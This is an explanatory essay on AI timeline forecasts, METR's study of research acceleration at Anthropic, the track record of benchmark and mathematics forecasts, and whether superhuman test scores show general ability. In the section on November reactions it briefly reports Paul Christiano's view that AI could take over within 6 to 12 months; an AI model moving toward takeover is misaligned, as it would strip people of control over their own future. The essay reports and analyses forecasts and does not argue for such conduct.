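| Filtered AI Futures Model | Runs of the full model that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The research-taste method extends the recent pace in a straight line. It has two dates because the forecasters ran it with and without uncertainty in its parameters. This method and the ones based on labor uplift and automation levels all leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates are too late if AI's effect on AI research keeps growing. The labor-uplift date could also be too early if staff overestimate how much AI helps them. Todd extended the automation graph too, and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

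The two dates for uplift per index point depend on when AI began to help. The forecasters get December 2027 if they trust the staff reports for the past year, and July if they assume there was no meaningful automation a year ago, because all the growth would have happened in a shorter time. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep the loop going without more computing power.

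The earliest date comes from filtering the full model's runs. The forecasters ran the model many times, varying unknown quantities such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. They kept only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, then took the median date. In the typical run they kept, AI already chose experiments as well as a median human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates became later.

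Filtering assumes that METR's estimate is correct, which is a strong assumption when such a result was so unlikely under the model. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast pace a 4% chance, and a study would report a fast pace 80% of the time if the pace were fast and 10% of the time if it were not. After such a report, the chance of a fast pace is 0.032/(0.032 + 0.096), or 25%, but filtering sets it to 100%. However, a surprise this large may mean that the model's 4% was badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues explored several explanations for the miss without reaching strong conclusions.

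They all now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, though they did not simply adopt the February date, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the same post calls for one. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic and several depend on the same METR study.

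### Later, then earlier again

The group's dates had already moved in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median shifted from 2027 to 2028 while he and his colleagues were writing *AI 2027*. It suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The later medians are for different milestones, so the first and last rows below are not directly comparable with the rest.

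| Date of the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later in 2025, largely because its new model included a smaller AI speedup of research before coding was fully automated. The measured trends then turned out faster than expected. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change was a judgment about what the milestone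 requires, which no measurement could have settled.

By August, the group thought that AI was progressing a little more slowly than in *AI 2027*. The ranges were still very wide. Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. The METR study then had an especially large effect because it concerned how much AI helps with research before it can do the research alone, the same quantity that had pushed the dates back in 2025. In less than three months, Lifland went from expecting automated coding around 2030 to expecting automated research in 2027.

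Forecasters should change their dates in response to evidence, and the group explains its reasons each time it does so. But a median that moves by two years after one study was not very reliable before it, and another study could move it back.

### Curves, surveys and chips

The blogger titotal made the best-known criticism of the group's earlier model in June 2025. In some versions of that model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinite series of doublings takes 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years, whether it starts at one second or one hour. Titotal argued that neither theory nor past data justified such a curve.

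In August, Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement about the shape of this curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, since different shapes give vastly different dates. They prefer a method called coding uplift, which depends less on the curve but more on what staff say about their own productivity.

Those reports vary widely. Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and their average answer in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a wider survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

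The amount of code is a less subjective measure, but it has a similar problem. METR (2026) calculated that if programmers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their overall uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It could be lower still if AI writes longer code for the same job.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) tests reports that AI speeds up researchers by asking how much compute they would give up to keep it. It uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers seven times as fast, making up for its loss would take 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11 times as much experimental compute. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of that compute to losing its AI models, and Tadepalli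 doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute. By the same formula, that implies AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI asked about the gain from using its latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which was already useful for coding. The gain over working without AI must be larger, but it is hard to see how that explains the gap between 1.3 and 7, let alone 12. Lifland and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that a bias would distort the trend much only if it grew over time, and that the same is true of METR's human timings. If staff always report twice the true gain, the forecast date moves later by only one doubling, about five months.

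Tadepalli's objection about experimental compute is stronger. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the power used for experiments. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helps no more than before. That would explain about a quarter of the extra 0.9. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) allowed for compute growing in proportion to AI uplift and concluded that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

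If Anthropic would add those chips only because AI made its researchers faster, AI arguably deserves some of the credit. But a forecast also depends on how long each cause can continue, and a company can keep raising the share of its chips that it uses for experiments only for a while, as with reinforcement learning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered the limit on that share.

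The evidence also comes from a single company. If AI help with research determined which company leads, a company with weaker internal models should fall further behind, yet Google DeepMind caught up in late 2026 with Gemini 4. Tadepalli notes that DeepMind's own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. This weakens the case that one company will pull far ahead more than the case that AI is speeding up research, since all three companies might be speeding up. DeepMind may also still be behind in unreleased models.

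Even a sound forecast for SAR does not show how soon TED-AI would follow. The AI Futures Project's model treats the move from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, which an SAR would do quickly. People who expect a longer wait usually think that AI needs data from law, medicine or management that a company cannot generate on its own computers. METR's study gives them little reason to change their minds, as Tadepalli argues, because it covers well-specified tasks at an AI company. An SAR could probably train models to pass most tests that a computer can score, but tests of judgment or of work with people might take longer.

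### Other reactions in November

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress and could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano was describing how soon a takeover could happen and Patel when he expects superintelligence, so these are not competing estimates of one date.

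The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people who changed their minds sharply because of METR should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. He also worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027.

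Tadepalli also changed his mind, but in the opposite direction. He first published an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, and he now considers TED-AI by the end of 2027 unlikely. Someone at the bottom of Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% range would also call it unlikely, so their forecasts may be closer than their titles suggest. They disagree more clearly about how much one partly redacted study of one company should change a forecast.

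## How past forecasts of test results turned out

Forecasts of test scores can usually be checked within a year or two, while nobody can check yet whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. People who followed AI closely predicted most 2025 benchmark scores fairly well, but almost everyone expected AI to take much longer than it did to solve famous open problems in mathematics.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

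Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the best AI scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analyzed the 421 responses together. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which greatly raised two of the starting scores.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
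| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on an AI chip. The AI system gets working code and tries to improve it. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 matches a strong solution by human experts. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, which is superhuman by that baseline, but on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

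The other four benchmarks count correct solutions. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 small problems from real software projects written in Python. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which contestants look for weaknesses in a program. OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has hundreds of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. A typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

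The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen participants gave and found that some had ignored the existing trend and expected the tasks to be hard. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Companies published them anyway, so part of the error came from misjudging what companies would disclose rather than what AI could do.

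The median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was seven percentage points too high. Participants argued that programming suits reasoning models, that companies work hard to do well on this benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly to about 90% once they start rising. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and can't fully explain why the score stopped at 81%. Probably only 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty, and different models have together solved 87% of the test.

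The log-odds scale, on which steady progress makes a straight line, gives a better comparison of the forecast errors. Measured on this scale from the scores after o3, AI made about half as much progress as the median forecaster expected on SWE-Bench Verified, almost twice as much on Cybench, and about 1.4 times as much on OSWorld. But OSWorld's makers kept changing the test, and an update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, so nobody knows exactly what AI would have scored on the original version.

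Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-Bench Verified. This is very good calibration, though only about a third of participants gave valid ranges.

Participants were worse at predicting AI's effects outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Participants also gave ranges they considered 80% likely to contain the result, but only 58% of those ranges did. They estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier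 score for those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same kinds of error. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and forecasting revenue of about $17 billion.

Half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much earlier than most surveyed experts expect it. They predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as participants who expected it later. Accurately forecasting next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that someone's forecast for the next decade is right.

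### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but luck probably played a part. According to Epoch AI, the median of the forecasts made before o3 came out was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% above it.

The test also had many errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, which fixed or removed 42% of the problems. In the main set, it corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 295. If models got none of those 128 faulty problems right in 2025, their score of 40.7% on the old version would equal 71% on the sound ones:

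40.7% / (1 − 128/300) ≈ 71%

This is an upper limit, because some errors may have been too small to affect the score. But a forecaster who expected 60% may have judged AI's mathematical ability more accurately than one who expected 40%. Epoch AI's analyst had expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The analyst now blames that expectation partly on reading too much into o3, though this explanation may be too self-critical.

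By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd. Some of the rise from 40.7% comes from the corrections, but models also improved a lot. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. In January 2026 Cotra used the Epoch Capabilities Index to help forecast a score of about 80% for the end of the year, which was much closer to the September score.

People who wrote the test were surprised too. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) recalls that AI scored about 2% when the benchmark appeared and was not expected to exceed 5% for years. It reached 10% to 25% within months. Epoch AI then flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025 to write a harder set, called Tier 4. Each problem had to be one that a professional would take seriously as research, and its answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more so that nobody would have to grade a proof.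 The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 10% in October 2025 to 90% by the summer of 2026.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could give its models an advantage. That advantage can't explain the whole rise, because Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 90%.

Epoch AI's newer tests consist of problems that nobody has solved. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes one of these tests, which has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each problem within a fixed budget.

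### A forecast for 2030 that AI passed in 2025

The LEAP panel did much worse than AI Digest's participants. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, it forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, well above the panel's forecast for 2030.

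The hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, so 14% is about two problems, 33% is five and 53% is eight. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Getting from one problem to three therefore required no ability that some model didn't already have, but eight problems is still far more than two.

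The panel members disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, which now looks like the better forecast. A September 2025 paper from the institute had already found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the older benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test.

The panel also underestimated AI use, though by a smaller margin. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

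### The largest miss

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2024, AI earned a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Two years later, it was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The list below comes mostly from Yang-Hui He.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | A Google DeepMind system scores 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad, enough for a gold medal |
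| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable disproves the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps can be reversed, in three or more dimensions |
| August 2026 | An internal OpenAI model finds the first non-sofic group, an algebraic object that mathematicians had sought for about 30 years |
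| August 2026 | An internal Claude model proves that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a question about 80 years old |
| September 2026 | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
| October 6, 2026 | OpenAI posts 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems |
| November 2026 | Mathematicians and AI prove the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers |

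The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. By November 27, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed both among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI. A computer has checked the Navier–Stokes proof, but the committee that decides on the prize will need more than a year.

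In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, as Todd describes the question. The median answer was about 2054, 29 years away. The question's wording leaves some doubt about how famous the problem had to be, but AI has now met both the loose and strict readings. It met the loose one with the unit distance result in May 2026 and the strict one with Navier–Stokes that September, 21 months after the survey.

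Experts who answered a year later were still far off. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027. In August 2025, *The Mathematician's Assistant* called AI resolving major conjectures a "distant prospect".

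A few people were closer. According to Todd, in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, predicted something like the progress that followed, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would do so at proving theorems by 2030. According to Yang-Hui He, colleagues took this for a joke because it extrapolated from only two points. The forecast now looks too cautious, but that doesn't make extrapolating from two points a more reliable method.

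By the spring of 2026, mathematicians who had examined the new proofs were quickly revising their expectations of AI. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation if a person had written it. The contributor also bet that progress would not level off soon and that AI would soon solve many more problems that nobody could dismiss as easy, a forecast that proved right within months.

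In her forecasts for 2026, Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. The unit distance proof probably makes this forecast wrong, unless "from scratch" also means choosing the problem.

The October results surprised even people who had seen the earlier ones. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says one of them, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, had seemed "complete science fiction". According to Yang-Hui He, mathematicians generally agree that the manuscripts range from work worthy of a Fields Medal, the field's highest honor for people under 40, to claims that are simply wrong. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly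 9%.

### Forecasts that came too early

Company leaders, by contrast, mostly expected progress too soon. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). He gave no criteria for judging the forecast, but it was wrong on any ordinary reading. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she was still fairly sure AI could not organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests or play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old.

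Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger also counts as a miss. His forecast was probably about a year early for the companies that build AI, where AI now writes most of the code, and it was further off for programmers elsewhere. The site marks two other forecasts as misses: Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Of its five settled forecasts, the site counts only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad as a hit.

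Todd concludes that leaders were only a little too optimistic over the 18 months before October 2026. Someone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. By that rule, the actual waits were one to three times as long as leaders forecast, whereas researchers' forecast of the wait for a famous mathematics problem was too long by a factor of about 17. These factors come from different questions, and Todd's is a rule of thumb, not an average over a complete list of forecasts. It is also unclear how widely his rule applies. For example, tripling Musk's forecast of 20 months would put AI smarter than any human in April 2029.

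*AI 2027* is one of the more accurate forecasts so far, even though its authors considered the scenario faster than their median expectation. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's estimate from August 2026 that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which is a delay of about two to five months over the sixteen months since publication. Two measures were ahead of the scenario, though. In the scenario, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year by then. METR's later estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic was about five months ahead.

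The estimate also covers the less disputed part of the *AI 2027* scenario. Most of the disagreement is about the jump from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

Many forecasters, including Todd, at first expected progress to slow at least partway to its pre-2024 pace. Todd had dropped this expectation by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts after that. But progress in 2026 was faster than even the new trend. In January, Cotra extended that trend to predict that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise 15 points during the year, from 154 to 169. The index reached 174 in November.

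Others treated percentages as if they rose in a straight line, as in the LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts. The best models had solved one problem in 15, or 7%, and the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030, a rise of five to seven points a year. Going from 7% to 14% in one year is a step of about 0.8 in log-odds, and four more yearly steps of that size would bring the score to 81%. The median expert's forecast for 2026 therefore implied a score far above 33% in 2030, unless progress slowed sharply after 2026.

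Another cause of the errors in mathematics was that Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas. This was sensible, since Epoch AI notes that models can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument that would be worthless as a proof.

Skill on FrontierMath carried over to new research problems, at least to those with proofs of up to 12 pages. The most direct evidence comes from First Proof (2026), the test on unpublished research mathematics. In its October 2026 round, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that runs Astra many times, solved nine for $1,888. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. Lucky guesses can't account for the scores, because referees grade full proofs.

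It carried over less well to problems that people had failed to solve. Epoch AI collected 49 open problems from mathematicians and physicists, who graded them by importance beforehand. By the autumn of 2026, according to Yang-Hui He, the results were:

| Grade | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

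AI solved five of these ten alone, and people working with AI solved the other five. Solving 20% in a few months is remarkable for problems that nobody had solved, but it is far below the 90% on Tier 4. Mathematicians knew the answers to the Tier 4 problems when they wrote them, so Yang-Hui He goes too far in concluding from Tier 4 that AI can solve a generic well-defined research problem 90% of the time. Those who doubted that test skill would carry over to unsolved problems were right that there was a gap, but they misjudged how many years it would take for that skill to matter.

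Forecasters could not have avoided all of these errors by extending trends more carefully. In 2024, AI had not solved any Millennium Prize Problem and no benchmark measured progress toward solving one, so there was no trend to extend. Forecasters had to judge how such a problem compared with the ones AI could already solve, and most thought a solution was much further away than it was.

### Few results, and the early ones first

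Few forecasts have been settled. AI Digest's 421 participants gave thousands of answers about benchmarks, but these can be checked against only five results, and the five are related. Epoch AI finds that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. A single unexpectedly good training method could therefore make every forecast too low. Only five of Todd's formal forecasts had been settled by October 2026. Three results fell within the stated range, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than forecast.

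The choice of forecasters affects the record too. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and three quarters of the participants gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People who follow AI that closely may know more about benchmarks than LEAP's economists do, so the difference between the two groups' results doesn't show which way of organizing a survey is better. Among hundreds of forecasters, a few will be right by luck, so Schmidt's success on mathematics would be stronger evidence of skill if someone had collected all of Schmidt's forecasts beforehand.

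Forecasts of when a milestone will arrive can look too late at first, because early arrivals can be scored before late ones. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster might give 30 milestones a median date 15 years away, with the same chance of arriving in each year. After two years, two or three will probably have arrived, all more than a decade early, and the other 27 or so can't count as late yet. Scoring only the ones that have arrived would wrongly suggest that the forecaster's dates were far too late. This bias makes the 2054 date look worse than it would if every milestone could be scored, though chance is an unlikely explanation for a run of famous problems solved within months. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as those for benchmark scores at the end of 2025, don't have this bias.

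Some forecasts from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 are still open. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made and discussed forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster expected a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge by 2060. The experts' median was 2046. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

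Hadshar cautioned at the time that there was little evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects such as AI, or to forecasts decades ahead. Their answers also depended on the wording. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public have underestimated recent AI progress the most. The superforecasters' forecast of 2060 had a 90% range starting in 2035, so it will be badly wrong if one system passes all four tests in the next eight years.

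## Whether superhuman scores show general ability

Someone could predict next year's test scores perfectly and still not know what AI will be able to do outside the tests. A superhuman score shows general ability only if three things are true. The score must reflect the skill the test is meant to measure. That skill must carry over to tasks outside the test, as it tends to in people. And the tests must cover what matters in real work.

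People assume that a railway dispatcher who gets ten out of ten on a timetable test hasn't memorized the answer key, can also explain a connection to a lost traveler, and has been doing the rest of the job for years. These assumptions are probably right for the dispatcher, but each needs its own evidence for an AI system with the same score.

### Leaked questions and tuned models

Developers train language models on much of the public web, which contains many test questions and their answers. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Suppose 40 of a test's 200 questions have leaked. If a model gets 95% of those right and 50% of the others, it scores 59%, nine points more than it would without the leak. If people average 55%, the leak raises the model's score from below the human average to a superhuman level.

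A developer can search the training data for long runs of words from the test, though this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders seldom have the data, so they check whether the score drops when they reword the questions, write new ones of the same kind, or move from questions about events before the model's knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data ends) to questions about later events.

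Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the last of these comparisons in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. One of their tasks was to pick the technical approach behind a scientific advance from a list of options. GPT-5.4 chose correctly for 83.0% of the advances from before its August 2025 cutoff and 79.2% of the later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.3 points. The later advances may have been harder to predict, which would explain some of the decline. Even if leaked results caused all of GPT-5.4's 3.8-point drop, they would explain only a small part of its lead over random guessing, which would score 25%.

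Answers can also leak during the test if the model is allowed to search the web. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) found that about 5% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, are written as if from a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that takes the test in 2026 can look up what happened.

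Tuning can raise a score even if no test questions have leaked. A developer who knows the test can train a model on similar questions, build a harness around it, or try many versions and publish the best result. Suppose 20 versions of a model each take a 100-question test. Each version would get 70% of questions right in the long run, and their errors are independent. The best score will be about 78% on average, but the version that earned it will probably score about 70% on a new test.

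Fresh questions are also the best way to detect tuning. If scores on the old and new questions rise together, the training improved the skill itself. The gain from a hand-written ARC-AGI-3 harness didn't carry over in this way. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Tuning during training is harder to measure from outside. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, but it doesn't say how much of the progress comes from their work.

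Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, tests that generate questions as they run, and question sets with strict access controls. The best models also do well on some such tests, including First Proof's unpublished research problems. High scores in late 2026 therefore probably reflect mostly skill, but a lead of a few points over people on an old public test is weak evidence of skill.

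### From the exam to other tasks

An exam for people can be short because its writers can assume that candidates have ordinary human abilities. The bar exam doesn't check whether a candidate can remember a meeting from last week, since nearly all adults can. A machine may lack such abilities. On the ten-ability measure of AGI, GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Much newer models still make mistakes on some of the easy picture questions in Humanity's First Exam.

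A machine may also get the right answers by a method that wouldn't work outside the test. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that did well on a language-understanding test by learning which keywords tended to go with the right answers. If the writers of a true-or-false test often use "never" in false statements, a model can score well by looking for that word. The test may still be valid for people, who rarely notice such patterns, but language models are probably much better at finding them.

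The order of difficulty can even be different for AI than for people. A designer who can finish a 30-hour project can usually finish a one-hour project of the same kind. But on the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of real freelance projects, AI's success rate does not fall as the projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

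Wu and colleagues tested whether skill at scientific reasoning carries over to forecasting science. In May 2026 they turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into four kinds of question and put them to six models. These are GPT-5.4's results for advances after its cutoff:

| Task | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the approach behind an advance | 79.2% right | 25% by guessing |
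| Say whether a described advance will happen by a given date | 49.1% right | 50% by guessing, 57% by always answering "no" |
| Propose a method that could achieve the advance | 5.0 out of 10 | – |
| Name the month when the advance will become public | 9.5 months too late on average | – |

GPT-5.4 was good at recognizing how an advance might come about but no better than chance at predicting whether it would. In one case, it predicted that a finding about painkillers would appear in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. Giving models more of the earlier research to read improved their forecasts but did not make them reliable.

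The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5.4 scored only 50.3% even on advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about. The questions may have tested something besides foresight, such as telling a real finding from a slightly altered description of it. GPT-5.4 also answered "no" to the painkiller question because such a narrow finding seemed unlikely by the deadline. That reasoning is usually sensible, but it works badly on a list drawn from findings that did happen.

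GPT-5.4 was also well behind the best models by December 2026, and the other five models in the study are older still. To show that skill transfers less well in machines than in people, researchers would need scientists' answers to the same questions, and the scientists might do no better than chance either. A team of AI forecasters had tied with professionals by summer 2026, at least in predicting world events.

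Some evidence also suggests that AI's skills are fairly broad. Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, which is why a capability index works. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but says the gaps no longer come from simple errors and are harder to describe. This assessment is one experienced user's impression, and its definition of AGI leaves out dealing with people and most actual jobs.

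The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has tried to explain why benchmarks have been so useful despite their flaws. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the critics' case that competition leads researchers to build models that exploit quirks of the test data, and that the resulting scores are especially misleading when they compare people with machines. Statistical theory called for locking the test questions away, but researchers put them online for everyone to use. Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Quanta Magazine gives the example of ImageNet, an image-classification test on which a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in 2012. The method then transformed the field, so the ranking on one narrow test had correctly indicated which method would be useful more widely.

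A benchmark can rank models correctly even if the scores themselves mean little. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* calls a benchmark a compass when it is used to rank models and a certificate when its scores are used to judge how capable a model is, and argues that each use needs its own evidence. Developers mostly need the rankings, but the claim that a model is superhuman needs the evidence for a certificate because it depends on the level of the score.

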